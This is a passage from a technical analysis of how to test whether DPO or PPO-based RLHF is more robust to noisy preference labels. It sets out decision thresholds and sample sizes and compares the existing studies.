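Each part of the claim implies a different result. The table's 3-point limit is a reasonable threshold for a practical difference, but researchers should set their own before the experiment.

| Part of the claim | Supporting result | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF is unsuitable for noisy data | At realistic error rates, well-tuned PPO no longer improves on the starting model | PPO keeps most of its improvement |
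| DPO is robust to noisy data | DPO's win rate falls by less than 3 points at a 30% error rate | It falls by more than 3 points |
| The choice of method causes the difference | PPO loses at least 3 points more than DPO, on several models and datasets | Both lose about the same, or DPO loses more |

A method may be robust to one kind of error and not another. If DPO withstands random label flips but learns a bias toward length, it has been shown to be robust only to random flips. For disagreement among annotators, the test should be whether a policy trained on one vote per pair serves each group about as well as a policy trained on the full split of votes, not whether the average win rate drops.

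To show that a method is robust, the whole margin of error around the estimated decline must lie below the 3-point limit. Failing to find a decline is not enough, because a small study will often miss one. For an 80% chance of showing robustness, a study needs about 4,400 prompts per arm if the true decline is zero, and about 9,800 if it is 1 point.

### How existing studies compare

The main studies each meet some of these requirements:

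| Study | PPO and DPO policies both tested? | Label quality | Kinds of error | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | DPO only | 5–50% flips | Random, near-ties, scoring errors | Gold model that labeled the training pairs |
| Kong and colleagues | DPO policy, but only the reward model for PPO | 10–40% flips | Random | Preferences in the test set |
| Wang and colleagues | DPO policy, but best-of-20 instead of PPO | 0%, 20%, 40% flips | Random, on top of existing errors | GPT-5 |
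| Chowdhury and colleagues, film reviews | Yes | 0%, 40% flips | Random | Classifier that labeled the training pairs |
| Coste and colleagues | PPO only | 0%, 25% flips | Random | Gold reward model |
| Ivison and colleagues | Yes | Not varied separately from the data | Real labels | 11 standard tests |
| Ye and colleagues | DPO only | Weak judge or oracle | Systematic | Automatic checks and GPT-4o |
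| *PLC-DPO* | DPO variants only | 5–30% flips, up to 30% ties | Random flips, ties | Reward model, with some checks by Claude |
| Luo and colleagues, language model | DPO variants only | 0–30% flips | Random | Separate reward model |

Chowdhury and colleagues come closest to making the central comparison, though only on a simple task and at one high flip rate. An experiment that combined Ye and colleagues' weak and perfect judges with a tuned PPO arm would fill the largest gap and need only modest resources.
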